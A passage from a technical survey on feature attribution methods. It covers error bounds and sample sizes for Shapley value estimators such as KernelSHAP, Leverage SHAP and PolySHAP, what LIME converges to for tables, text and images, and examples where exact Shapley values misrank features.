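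These figures are far lower than the 17 million and 210 million for permutation sampling, but the guarantee is weaker because a total error of 0.1 could fall almost entirely on one feature. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 on every feature this way requires limiting the total error to 0.01, which takes 30 million evaluations for 100 features. So the union bound is not wasteful for someone who needs every score to be accurate.

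Neither bound is very useful at the budgets people use. With 100 features, SHAP defaults to 2,248 evaluations, for which the formula of Li and colleagues permits a total error of 1.15. If no score is negative, the scores add up to at most 1, so the square root of the sum of their squares is also at most 1. An explanation that gave every feature a score of zero would therefore satisfy the bound. If such budgets give good estimates in practice, real models must be easier than the worst case, and a useful bound has to account for how much easier.

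### Leverage SHAP

One measure is how nearly additive v is. In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed that many estimators have leading error terms of the same form. Each sampled coalition contributes the difference between v(S) and a surrogate's value, multiplied by a known weight. For a plain weighted average the surrogate is zero, so the whole of v adds noise. Regression estimators such as KernelSHAP subtract an additive surrogate as part of the fit, so only the part of v that the surrogate misses adds noise. In the running example, the term 2·x1 therefore adds none. Liu and colleagues also proved that the leading term is a good approximation once m is of order d times a power of log d, so the result is relevant to samples of practical size.

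*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) turns this advantage of regression into a guarantee. Its method, Leverage SHAP, solves the same regression as KernelSHAP but samples coalitions by their leverage scores. A coalition's leverage score measures how much the fit relies on that coalition's row in the regression. Rows with information that few others contain have high scores, and a sample that misses them can give a poor fit.

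Computing leverage scores normally requires going through every row, here 2^d − 2 of them. Musco and Witter found a formula that avoids this:

1. The scores must add up to v with all features minus v with none. This fixes their average, so the regression only has to find how each score differs from it. Centring the mask of a coalition of size s accordingly turns its ones into 1 − s/d and its zeros into −s/d. The squared length of the centred mask is s(d−s)/d.
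2. The regression gives the coalition a weight of 1/(C(d,s)·s·(d−s)), leaving out a constant factor that does not affect the fit.
3. Over all coalitions together, the weighted centred masks carry the same amount of information about every direction in which the scores can vary, namely 1/d.
4. The leverage score is the weight times the squared length, divided by 1/d. Everything cancels except 1/C(d,s).

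With d = 4, a coalition of one or three features has a leverage score of 1/4, and a coalition of two has 1/6. There are C(d,s) coalitions of size s, so each size has a total leverage of 1. To sample by leverage, the program therefore picks a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability, then picks a random coalition of that size.

KernelSHAP instead picks size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(d−s)), so very small and very large coalitions are the most likely sizes. With 100 features, about 20 per cent of its draws have size 1 or 99, compared with 2 per cent under leverage sampling. About 0.4 per cent have size 50, compared with 1 per cent under leverage sampling.

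The theorem concerns the quantity that the regression minimises, the weighted sum of squared differences between v and the additive surrogate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the scores from Leverage SHAP bring this sum to within a factor of 1 + ε of its minimum. The number of evaluations needed, on average, is of order

$$d\,\log\frac{d}{\delta}+\frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

For a fixed accuracy and confidence, the required number of evaluations grows as d log d. The theorem covers paired sampling and sampling without replacement. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, it leaves the constant factor unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate how many evaluations are needed. It also does not strictly apply to the released software, which fixes the number of coalitions of each size instead of drawing it at random. Musco and Witter believe the guarantee still holds for the software, but have not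 proved it.

### From a good fit to accurate scores

Users care about the scores, not the regression's objective. Because every direction carries the same information, a fit that is close to optimal also has scores close to the optimal ones, which are the Shapley values. Musco and Witter's corollary is that the sum of squared errors is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\gamma\,\sum_i\phi_i^2,\qquad \gamma=\frac{\sum_{0<|S|<d}w(|S|)\big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\big)^2}{\frac1d\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2}$$

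where w(s) is the weight from step 2 and φ̄ is the average score. The numerator of γ is the misfit that remains when the additive surrogate is as good as it can be. The denominator measures how much the scores differ from one another. An additive model has γ = 0, and KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP both recover its scores exactly as soon as the sampled coalitions determine a unique fit.

For the running example, the best additive surrogate is 2·x1 + (x2 + x3 + x4)/3. If k of features 2, 3 and 4 are present, the surrogate is too high by k/3, except when all three are present, when it is exact. The misfit, the weighted sum of the squared differences, is 5/24. The scores 2, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 average 3/4, which gives a denominator of 25/48, so γ = (5/24)/(25/48) = 0.4.

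The squared scores add up to 13/3. With ε = 0.1, the corollary limits the sum of squared errors to 0.17 and the total error to 0.42, which is more than the score of feature 2. Adding 96 features that do not affect the function's output lowers γ to 0.20 and the limit on the total error to 0.29. Reaching the same ε then takes more evaluations, however, because m grows with d.

Musco and Witter also varied γ in experiments and found that all the regression-based estimators became less accurate as γ rose. The dependence on γ therefore does not seem to be just a by-product of the proof.

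### Guarantees for KernelSHAP

Leverage SHAP got its error guarantee by changing the sampling distribution, so the more widely used KernelSHAP still lacked one. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) gave the first guarantee for KernelSHAP with a finite number of evaluations. Its framework also covers Leverage SHAP and estimators that average instead of fitting a regression, and it shows how much the choice of sampling distribution matters.

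For regression estimators, the number of evaluations required by their theorem has two parts. The first ensures that the sampled coalitions determine all the scores, and it grows with log(d/δ) times the largest ratio of a coalition's leverage score to its probability of being drawn. Leverage SHAP makes this ratio d − 1 for every coalition. KernelSHAP rarely draws coalitions of middling size, so their ratio rises to roughly (d/2)·ln d, which puts KernelSHAP at a modest disadvantage of a logarithmic factor. With 100 features, the largest ratio is 259 for KernelSHAP and 99 for Leverage SHAP. With 1,000 features, it is about 3,700 and 999.

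The other part depends on where the additive surrogate fits badly, because the same ratio multiplies the squared misfit at each coalition. With 100 features, KernelSHAP's ratio is only about 10 for coalitions of size 1 or 99. If most of the misfit lies there, KernelSHAP can need fewer evaluations than Leverage SHAP. Leverage SHAP has the advantage when the model's features interact mainly in medium-sized coalitions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best distribution depends on the problem.

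They also say that the main limitation of all these results is that a user cannot calculate the bound for a particular model, because the misfit depends on v at every coalition. The theorems explain why the estimators work and how the computation they need grows, but an error figure for one explanation still requires repeated runs or the error bars of Mayer and Wüthrich.

Covert and Lee left open whether KernelSHAP is unbiased at a finite m. Mayer and Wüthrich showed that, strictly speaking, it is not, because there is always some chance that the sampled coalitions do not determine a unique solution, and the estimate then has no definite value. In their examples, the bias among samples with a unique solution was negligible.

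### Why paired sampling works

Paired sampling evaluates each sampled coalition S together with its complement Sᶜ, the features that S leaves out. Practitioners used it for years because it reduced error, without a general explanation of why. The explanation starts by splitting v into two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}$$

Swapping a coalition for its complement changes the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. Fumagalli and colleagues point out in their paper on odd estimators that the Shapley values depend only on the odd part.

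If feature i joins coalition S in one order of arrival, it joins the complement of S ∪ {i} in the reverse order. For an even function, the first contribution is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) and the second is v(S) − v(S ∪ {i}). These cancel, so the even part adds nothing to any score.

For the product x2·x3·x4, the odd part is 1/2 if all three features are present, −1/2 if all three are absent, and 0 otherwise. The even part is 1/2 in both of those cases and 0 otherwise. Unpaired sampling needs many draws to average out the even part, whereas each pair cancels it immediately. For feature 2, an order and its reverse give an estimate with half the variance of one from two independent orders, for the same amount of computation.

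Pairing works in much the same way for regression. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that when every coalition is sampled with its complement, the least-squares problem splits into two separate fits, one to the odd part and one to the even part. The Shapley values depend only on the odd fit, so errors in the even fit don't affect them.

If v has no interactions among more than two features, pairing makes the estimates exact. For the product x2·x3, the feature added later receives the whole effect in one order, and the other feature receives it in the reversed order, so each gets the correct average of 1/2. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that a single order and its reverse are enough for every model of this kind. Paired KernelSHAP needs d − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements. With 100 features, that is 198 evaluations plus the empty and full coalitions, even though the model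 may contain 4,950 pairwise interactions.

Pairing an order with its reverse does not always give exact Shapley values when three features interact. In x2·x3·x4, the feature added second gets no credit in either order, so one pair gives scores of 1/2, 0 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 each.

Permutation sampling also has an advantage that Mayer and Wüthrich call additive recovery. If v is a sum of functions of separate groups of features, a single order gives each group the correct total. In the running example, any order gives feature 1 its exact score of 2 and gives features 2, 3 and 4 a combined score of 1, so only the division among those three needs more sampling. KernelSHAP lacks this property, even with pairing. In a test with five features, two of which did not interact with the other three, one pair of orders gave the exact scores for those two, while paired KernelSHAP with 100 random samples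 estimated a score of −0.815 as −0.859.

Pairing does not always help, because the complement uses an evaluation that could have gone to a fresh coalition. If v is odd, v(Sᶜ) is −v(S), so evaluating it adds no information. Li and colleagues derived the exact condition under which pairing lowers the expected squared error of their averaging estimator. It holds whenever v(S)·v(Sᶜ) is positive on average, as it always is if v never changes sign. If the average is negative enough, pairing makes the estimate worse, which they also observed in experiments.

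Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing improves KernelSHAP, but they compare n pairs with n single coalitions, so the paired version gets twice as many evaluations. With the same number of evaluations, pairing is not guaranteed to help regression in general either, though the measured results mostly favour it (see "Benchmarks against exact Shapley values").

### Adding interactions to the regression

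If so many samples are needed because the surrogate fits poorly, a richer surrogate should need fewer. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds products of features to the regression. The surrogate then has a coefficient for each single feature and one for each chosen group T, which is added only when every feature in T is present. After the fit, PolySHAP divides each group's coefficient equally among its members and adds the shares to their individual coefficients.

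In the running example, adding the single term x2·x3·x4 lets the surrogate match v exactly, so the misfit is zero. The fitted coefficients are 2 for feature 1, 0 for features 2, 3 and 4, and 1 for the product. Splitting the product's coefficient equally among features 2, 3 and 4 gives each its correct score of 1/3, and feature 1 keeps its correct score of 2. The fit needs only enough coalitions to determine five coefficients, and the constraint on the total fixes one of them once the other four are known.

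Fumagalli, Witter and Musco proved that PolySHAP returns the exact Shapley values of v if the regression uses all coalitions, whatever terms it includes. This is because the Shapley values come from projecting v onto the additive functions, and projecting v first onto a larger set that contains the additive functions, then onto the additive functions themselves, gives the same answer. A poor choice of terms therefore wastes evaluations but does not bias the result in the long run. This is an advantage over explaining a surrogate in place of the model.

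The guarantee for Leverage SHAP also holds with d replaced by the number of terms in the regression, so the computation required depends on that number. The table gives the number of terms when the regression includes every interaction up to a given order.

| Features (d) | No interactions | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,500 | 166,667,500 |

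A unique fit needs roughly as many evaluations as there are terms, and the time to solve the regression grows with the number of evaluations times the square of the number of terms. With 100 features and all interactions up to order 3, solving the smallest such regression would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, however fast the model runs.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco proved that paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same scores as paired PolySHAP with all second-order terms, for any v, provided there are enough samples to fit those terms. They conjectured that each odd order likewise matches the next even one, and Fumagalli and colleagues later proved this using the split into odd and even parts. With paired samples, the first gain over KernelSHAP therefore comes at order 3, which has many more terms to fit.

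The practical solution is to include only some third-order terms. In their experiments with 60 or more features, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco could include only a few of them and saw modest improvements. OddSHAP, covered in the benchmarks section, uses a tree model to select the most important interactions. The guarantee also assumes sampling by the leverage scores of the regression with interactions, and no simple formula for those scores is known. PolySHAP recommends using the scores for the additive case instead, having found little difference between the two.

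### Ranks and signs

Users often see an explanation as a ranking of features, or as a list of features that counted for and against a decision. A bound on total error does not directly guarantee that the order or the signs are correct. Two features can swap places if the higher score is underestimated, and the lower one overestimated, by more than half the gap between them. For a gap of g, this can happen once the total error exceeds g/√2. A score's sign can flip once the total error exceeds the score's absolute value.

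In the running example with 96 unused features, an error of −1/6 on feature 2 and +1/6 on an unused feature would make their estimates equal, with a sum of squared errors of 1/18, or about 0.056. At ε = 0.1 the corollary permits 0.085, so it does not rule out an unused feature ranking above one the model uses. Ruling that out requires an ε below about 0.065. The required ε shrinks with the square of the gap between the two features' Shapley values, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of evaluations.

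A user who wants to know which of two features has the higher score can estimate the difference directly. The analysis by Liu and colleagues covers any weighted sum of scores, including a difference. With permutation sampling, the user can record the difference in each order and compute the standard error of the average. Combining the two features' separate error bars can be misleading because the errors may be correlated. In the running example, features 2 and 3 share the same credit, so when one estimate is too high the other tends to be too low. After 1,000 orders, each score has a standard error of 0.015. Treating the estimates as independent would give a standard error of 0.021 for the difference, but the correct figure is 0.026. The true scores of these two features are equal, so one will usually have the higher estimate by chance, however large the sample.

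## What LIME converges to, and how many samples it needs

KernelSHAP estimates scores defined by the Shapley formula, but Ribeiro and colleagues defined LIME by a procedure, so it was unclear at first what its scores approach as m grows. Later work derived the limits for the versions of LIME that the Python library applies to tables, text and images. These results leave out the optional step that keeps only K features and the penalty on large coefficients (ridge regression) that the library adds by default. The penalty makes almost no difference when the altered inputs have appreciable weights, but it can dominate when the weights are tiny.

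### Tables

For a table of continuous features, the library first divides each feature's range into p bins with equal shares of the training rows. The default is four. To create an altered row, it picks a bin at random for each feature, independently of the others, and draws a value inside that bin. The surrogate's inputs record only whether each feature landed in the same bin as the row being explained. If h features landed in a different bin, the altered row has weight exp(−h/(2σ²)), where σ is the kernel width. (The library halves the exponent in the original paper's formula.)

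Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that the scores settle at fixed values as m grows, provided the model's output is bounded. Their formula simplifies to

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_w\big[f\mid x_i\text{ in the input's bin}\big]-\mathbb{E}_w\big[f\mid x_i\text{ in another bin}\big]$$

where E_w is the weighted average over altered rows. A feature that the model ignores therefore gets a score of zero in the limit. Two rows that share all their bins get the same explanation, even if the model gives them different outputs, while two nearly identical rows on either side of a bin edge can get very different ones.

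For a linear model, the kernel width has no effect, and a feature's score is its slope (its partial derivative) times a factor: the feature's average value in the input's bin minus its average over the other bins. This factor varies between features, so the ratio of two scores need not match the ratio of the slopes. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, had already found this in a simplified version of LIME. For the model 10·x1 − 10·x2 with ten features, the scores of the first two were about 11.4 and −4.1, and the rest were zero apart from sampling noise. The kernel width did matter in that version, and reducing it from 1 to 0.53 made x2's score vanish.

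With the library's own settings, changing the number of bins can have the same effect. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, has slope a, and equals 1 in the row being explained. With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and 1 falls in the third bin. The factor multiplying a is 2.5 − (−7.5 − 2.5 + 7.5)/3, or about 3.3. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and 1 falls in the middle bin. The factor is then 0, so the score is 0 whatever the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this comparison on a linear model with ten features, all near the middle of their ranges. Every score went from clearly nonzero with four bins to nearly zero with five, in theory and in 100 runs of LIME.

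A zero score can be reasonable for a feature near its average. Under marginal removal, this feature's Shapley value is a, and it would also be zero at the average. But LIME's score depends too heavily on the number of bins, which is an arbitrary setting. With four bins, the score is 3.3a for a value of 1 and −3.3a for a value of −1. With five bins, it is zero for both. A user who sees a zero cannot tell whether the model ignores the feature or the bins happen to cancel.

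The theorem also gives a sufficient sample size, but it is far too large to be useful. For ten features, outputs between −1 and 1, and a total error below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, this sample size exceeds 10²⁰ altered rows. LIME draws 5,000 by default, and in experiments with 10 and 20 features its scores already clustered around the predicted limits.

### Text and images

The text version of LIME draws the number of distinct words to delete uniformly from 1 to the total in the document, then chooses which ones. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that its scores also converge. If the model outputs 1 when a particular word is present and 0 otherwise, that word scores 1 and the others score 0. If the model is linear in TF-IDF, which is high for words frequent in the document but rare elsewhere, each word's score is about 1.36 times its coefficient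 times its TF-IDF value, given a wide kernel and a document with many different words. This formula matched 100 runs on a document of 29 distinct words, even at the default kernel width.

The image version of LIME keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2 and by default replaces a dropped one with its own average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that its scores also converge in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (2021). For a linear model, a superpixel's score is the sum over its pixels of the model's coefficient times the difference between the actual and replacement values. A patch of plain blue sky therefore scores close to zero, even if its coefficients are large, because replacing it with its average colour hardly changes it.

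For smooth models, this result links LIME to integrated gradients, which average the model's gradient along a straight path between the replacement image and the original. Garreau and Mardaoui summed the integrated gradients within each superpixel and compared the top five superpixels with LIME's. The overlap (the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either) averaged 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer but only 0.35 for the much larger InceptionV3. Choosing superpixels at random would give about 0.05. So for large networks, LIME's limit is only loosely related to this linear approximation.

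For nonlinear models, the limit depends on the kernel width. Mardaoui and Garreau give an example in which the word "came" has a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. The default width is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the width.

The proven bounds on sample size are again enormous. At the default width, the image bound contains a factor of e⁶⁴, about 6 × 10²⁷, and the text bound a factor of e¹⁶⁰. The proofs allow for weights as small as e⁻⁸, or 0.0003, but a typical image mask has a weight of about 0.5. In experiments on simple models, 1,000 altered images or 5,000 altered texts were enough for LIME's results to match the predicted limits closely.

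### Effects that need several features

LIME's image and text versions treat interactions very differently because they draw different masks. Suppose an effect occurs only when k particular features are all present. If each feature stays with probability 1/2, all k are present in a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the masks.

If the coalition size is uniform from 0 to d, much as in Leverage SHAP, each feature stays with a probability t that is uniform between 0 and 1, as in Owen's integral. All k features stay with probability tᵏ, which averages 1/(k+1). For k = 20, the effect is active in one in 21 of these coalitions, compared with about one in a million masks drawn uniformly. LIME's default 1,000 image masks therefore have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it, while 1,000 coalitions of uniform size would include it about 48 times. Text LIME also samples sizes almost uniformly, but it always deletes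 at least one word, so with 100 words the effect would be active in about one text in 26.

The mask distribution also changes the scores in the limit. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a model that detects a shape spread over k superpixels. With a wide kernel, each of these superpixels gets a score of about 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, the Banzhaf value of a k-way product. For text, the formulas of Mardaoui and Garreau imply that each word in a k-way product gets a score of about 6/((k+1)(k+2)) when the kernel is wide and the document is long. The table compares these scores with Shapley values for an effect of size 1.

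| Features needed (k) | Active in uniform masks | Active with uniform sizes | Image LIME score | Text LIME score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 21 | 0.000002 | 0.013 | 0.05 |

More samples would not fix the image scores, since these are the values with unlimited sampling. If a model needs 20 superpixels to recognise an object, image LIME gives each of them a score near zero, even though removing any one would eliminate the whole effect. Redundant superpixels also get scores near zero. If any one of 20 is enough, the output falls only when all 20 are missing, which happens in about one uniform mask in a million, as rarely as all 20 being present.

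### When the weights vanish

LIME can also be unstable from one random seed to the next. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, attribute this to small weights combined with the ridge penalty. They use Euclidean distance, so the squared distance between a mask and the original is the number of superpixels removed, h. With a width of 0.25, the formula in the original LIME paper then gives a weight of e^(−16h).

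With 20 superpixels, a typical mask removes 10 and has a weight of e⁻¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a mask that removes one has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. Of the 2²⁰ possible masks, 21 remove at most one superpixel, so they make up about 2 in 100,000 draws.

Ridge regression minimises the weighted squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, with λ = 1 by default. In a run with 2,000 masks, the least altered image usually has about three superpixels missing and a weight of about 10⁻²¹. The penalty then outweighs the data almost completely and pushes every score close to zero. The ranking of the scores depends on the two or three masks that removed the fewest superpixels, so another seed can give a completely different ranking.

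The average weight is about 2⁻²⁰, so the weights of about a million masks add up to 1, the value of λ. Each additional superpixel doubles the number of masks needed.

Tan and colleagues proved that LIME's total error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ for a sample size of order

$$\frac{d^9\,2^{8d}\,e^{8/\sigma^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{4d}{\delta}$$

provided λ is no larger than the number of masks. Their alternative, GLIME-Binomial, draws masks in proportion to their weights and then counts each one equally. For this version, the sufficient sample size is of order

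$$\frac{d^5\,e^{4/\sigma^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{4d}{\delta}$$

Tan and colleagues conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples than GLIME-Binomial. However, the theorems give sample sizes that are sufficient, so comparing them does not show how many samples either method needs. For d = 20 and σ = 0.25, the factors that depend on d and σ are about 10¹¹⁵ for LIME and 10³⁴ for GLIME-Binomial, both too large to be practical. The number of masks required doubles with each added superpixel, which is more convincing evidence that the growth is exponential.

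Sampling from the weighted distribution is easy because the Euclidean weight is a product of one factor per superpixel. GLIME-Binomial keeps each superpixel independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). It has the same limit as LIME, but every mask has a weight of 1, so the data term outweighs the penalty with fewer samples.

This fixes the vanishing weights, but a width of 0.25 is still too small. At that width, GLIME-Binomial removes a given superpixel about once in nine million draws. In 400 masks of 20 superpixels, the chance of removing even one superpixel is below 0.1 per cent. With the library's halved exponent, the expected number of removals across all 400 masks is still below three. A regression on 400 almost entirely unaltered images will give much the same answer for every seed but has almost no information about which superpixels matter. The high stability that Tan and colleagues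 measured at this width (see "Tests of fidelity, repeatability and agreement between methods") is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. With σ = 1 in the same formula, an average mask removes about five of the 20 superpixels, so the regression has altered images from which to estimate their effects.

### Which distance the library uses

Tan and colleagues set the distance to Euclidean, as the original LIME paper recommends for images. The library's default for images is cosine distance, as Garreau and Mardaoui describe. The cosine distance between a mask and the original is 1 minus the square root of the share of superpixels kept, so it never exceeds 1. The table gives the weights for 20 superpixels and a kernel width of 0.25.

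| Superpixels removed | Euclidean, original formula | Euclidean, halved exponent | Cosine, library default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0003 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 10⁻³⁵ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.87 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 10⁻³⁵ | 0.50 |
| 19 | 10⁻¹³² | 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.008 |

With the default cosine distance, 1,000 masks have a total weight of about 500, so a penalty of 1 has little effect. Default image LIME can still vary between seeds, mainly because of ordinary sampling noise. The collapse that Tan and colleagues describe affects users who switch to Euclidean distance without widening the kernel. Other software can have the same problem. An explanation library from deel-ai uses Euclidean distance by default, and according to its documentation, all the weights will be close to 0 unless the kernel width is adapted to the input size.

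### What "local" means with many features

For tabular data, the LIME library sets the kernel width to 0.75·√d. (Garreau and von Luxburg write it as √(0.75d), which is slightly wider.) Widening the kernel as d grows keeps the weights from vanishing. Even a row that matches in no bin has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a row that matches in every bin.

The disadvantage is that the weights barely favour nearby rows. With four bins, an altered row shares the input's bin on a quarter of the features on average. The next table shows how little the default weights change this fraction. Its last column gives the approximate standard deviation of the weights as a percentage of a typical weight.

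| Features (d) | Average shared bins, equal weights | Average shared bins, default weights | Spread of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.67 | 12% |
| 100 | 25 | 25.17 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 250.17 | 1% |

For any d, the weighting raises the average number of bins a sample shares with the input by only about one sixth of a bin. With hundreds of features, tabular LIME is therefore close to an unweighted regression over the whole range of the training data. Its explanation is specific to the input mainly because the surrogate's features are defined by the bins the input is in.

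The default image settings are not much more local. With 20 or more superpixels, half are missing on average before weighting, and cosine weighting lowers that number by only about 0.8 superpixels. Tan and colleagues found that for ImageNet photographs, the distance from LIME's altered images to the original was typically about 0.7 times the length of the original's pixel vector.

Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on a two-feature function that was flat except for one bump. LIME gave the first feature a high score for inputs that shared the bump's bin on that feature but were far from the bump, where the model was flat. They expect such artefacts to be less visible with many features, because inputs then line up with a bump less often.

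Narrowing the kernel does not solve the problem, because the weights become tiny again. The kernel width would have to fall from 7.5 to about 0.39 for the rows to share a weighted average of 90 of 100 bins with the input, and the average weight of LIME's altered rows would then be about 10⁻⁵⁶. With many features, explanations that are local in this sense require sampling rows near the input.

GLIME-Gauss, one of the alternatives that Tan and colleagues propose, does this by adding random noise to the input. It needs no replacement values, but it measures sensitivity to small changes, whereas masking measures the effect of removing features. As the noise shrinks, the scores approach the model's gradient. In the running example, f = 2·x1 + x2·x3·x4, the gradient at the all-ones input is 2, 1, 1 and 1, while equally weighted masks give scores of 2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4. For a tree ensemble, whose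 output is constant between splits, noise too small to cross a split gives every feature a score of zero.

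## Cases in which exact Shapley values mislead

Exact algorithms and error bounds address only estimation error. Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and Olivier Létoffé argue that a user could remove all of that error and still draw the wrong conclusion. Since 2023 they have published models in which the exact Shapley value is zero for a feature that determines the output and nonzero for a feature that plays no part in determining it.

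### A tree with two features

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives one of the simplest examples, a regression tree with two binary features. The tree outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x2 = 0 and 3/2 if x2 = 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Changing x2 has no effect while x1 = 1, so {1} is the only abductive explanation. Feature 1 is therefore relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

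For the Shapley values, all four inputs are equally likely, and v(S) is the average output over the inputs that match (1, 1) on the features in S.

| Known features (S) | Outputs of matching inputs | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |

Two features can arrive in two orders, which count equally:

- If feature 1 arrives first, it raises v from 3/4 to 1, a contribution of 1/4. Feature 2 then adds nothing.
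- If feature 2 arrives first, it raises v from 3/4 to 5/4, a contribution of 1/2. Feature 1 then lowers v from 5/4 to 1, a contribution of −1/4.

Feature 1 therefore scores (1/4 − 1/4)/2 = 0, and feature 2 scores (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4.

Feature 1's score of zero depends on carefully chosen outputs. If the tree outputs a and b instead of −1/2 and 3/2, feature 1 scores (4 − a − 3b)/8 and feature 2 scores (b − a)/8. Feature 1 then scores zero only if a + 3b is exactly 4, which would rarely happen in a trained model. The ranking stays wrong over a much wider range of outputs. With a = −1/2 and b = 1.4, the scores are about 0.04 and 0.24. The values a and b determine both scores, even though the tree never outputs either of them when x1 = 1.

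### Yes-or-no classifiers

An easy fix for the tree is to explain whether the output equals 1 instead of the output itself. Whether it equals 1 depends only on x1, so the scores become 1/2 and 0. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small decision trees with numbered classes. The standard SHAP software had ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, but did so for none after the change.

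The fix does not help with classifiers that already output 0 or 1, because it can only reverse the signs of the scores. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with four binary features. The model outputs 1 only when x4 = 1 and exactly one of the other three features is 0, so it outputs 0 when all four features are 1. Holding features 1, 2 and 3 at 1 guarantees an output of 0, and no minimal sufficient set contains feature 4. Yet feature 4 scores 0.17, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.12 that each of the other features scores.

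*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* measures how common such cases are by checking all 16 inputs to each of the 65,536 Boolean functions of four features.

| What happens for at least one input | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% |
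| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not | 4.0% |

Features are ranked here by absolute Shapley value. A function counts if the problem occurs for even one of its 16 inputs, so these percentages overstate how often a user would meet the problem. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 105,184 of the 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, or about 10 per cent. Every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one in just over 1,500 combinations.

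The same study also covered decision trees trained on six public data sets with six to ten binary features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3 to 59 per cent of inputs, depending on the data set, and for more than half of the inputs in three of the data sets. No relevant feature scored exactly zero. (The section "Benchmarks against exact Shapley values" covers how well the SHAP software reproduced the exact scores.)

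### Continuous models

Many models used in practice have smoothly varying outputs, so *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) extends the argument to Lipschitz continuous models. The output of such a model never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Researchers use this property to make models robust to small malicious changes to their inputs.

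Their example is a continuous function of two features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. It is defined by four formulas that contain a nonzero constant α, and its output is 1 whenever x1 = 1. For the input (1, 1), v is 1 − α with no features known, 1 + α with only feature 2 known, and 1 whenever feature 1 is known. The exact scores are therefore 0 for feature 1 and α for feature 2, and the misplaced credit can be arbitrarily large. They also sketch how to smooth the joins between the formulas to make the function differentiable as many times as required.

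A continuous feature almost never equals exactly 1, but the example still works if small differences in output do not matter. With α = 1/4 and the input (0.99, 1), holding x1 at 0.99 keeps the output between 0.92 and 0.99 whatever x2 is, so feature 1 still determines the output to within 0.1. Yet the scores are about −0.02 for feature 1 and 0.26 for feature 2.

### What counts as important

These calculations are correct, but whether the scores mislead depends on what a user takes them to mean. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, call scores misleading if an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score or a relevant feature gets zero. The Shapley axioms don't rule out either case. The null-player axiom requires a zero score for a feature that never changes v, but feature 2 of the tree changes v when x1 is unknown.

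A Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between this output and the average output. For the tree, that difference is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. The scores explain why the output is 1 instead of the average of 3/4, whereas an abductive explanation identifies feature values that guarantee an output of 1. Using the scores to find what guarantees the output is therefore a misuse of correct scores.

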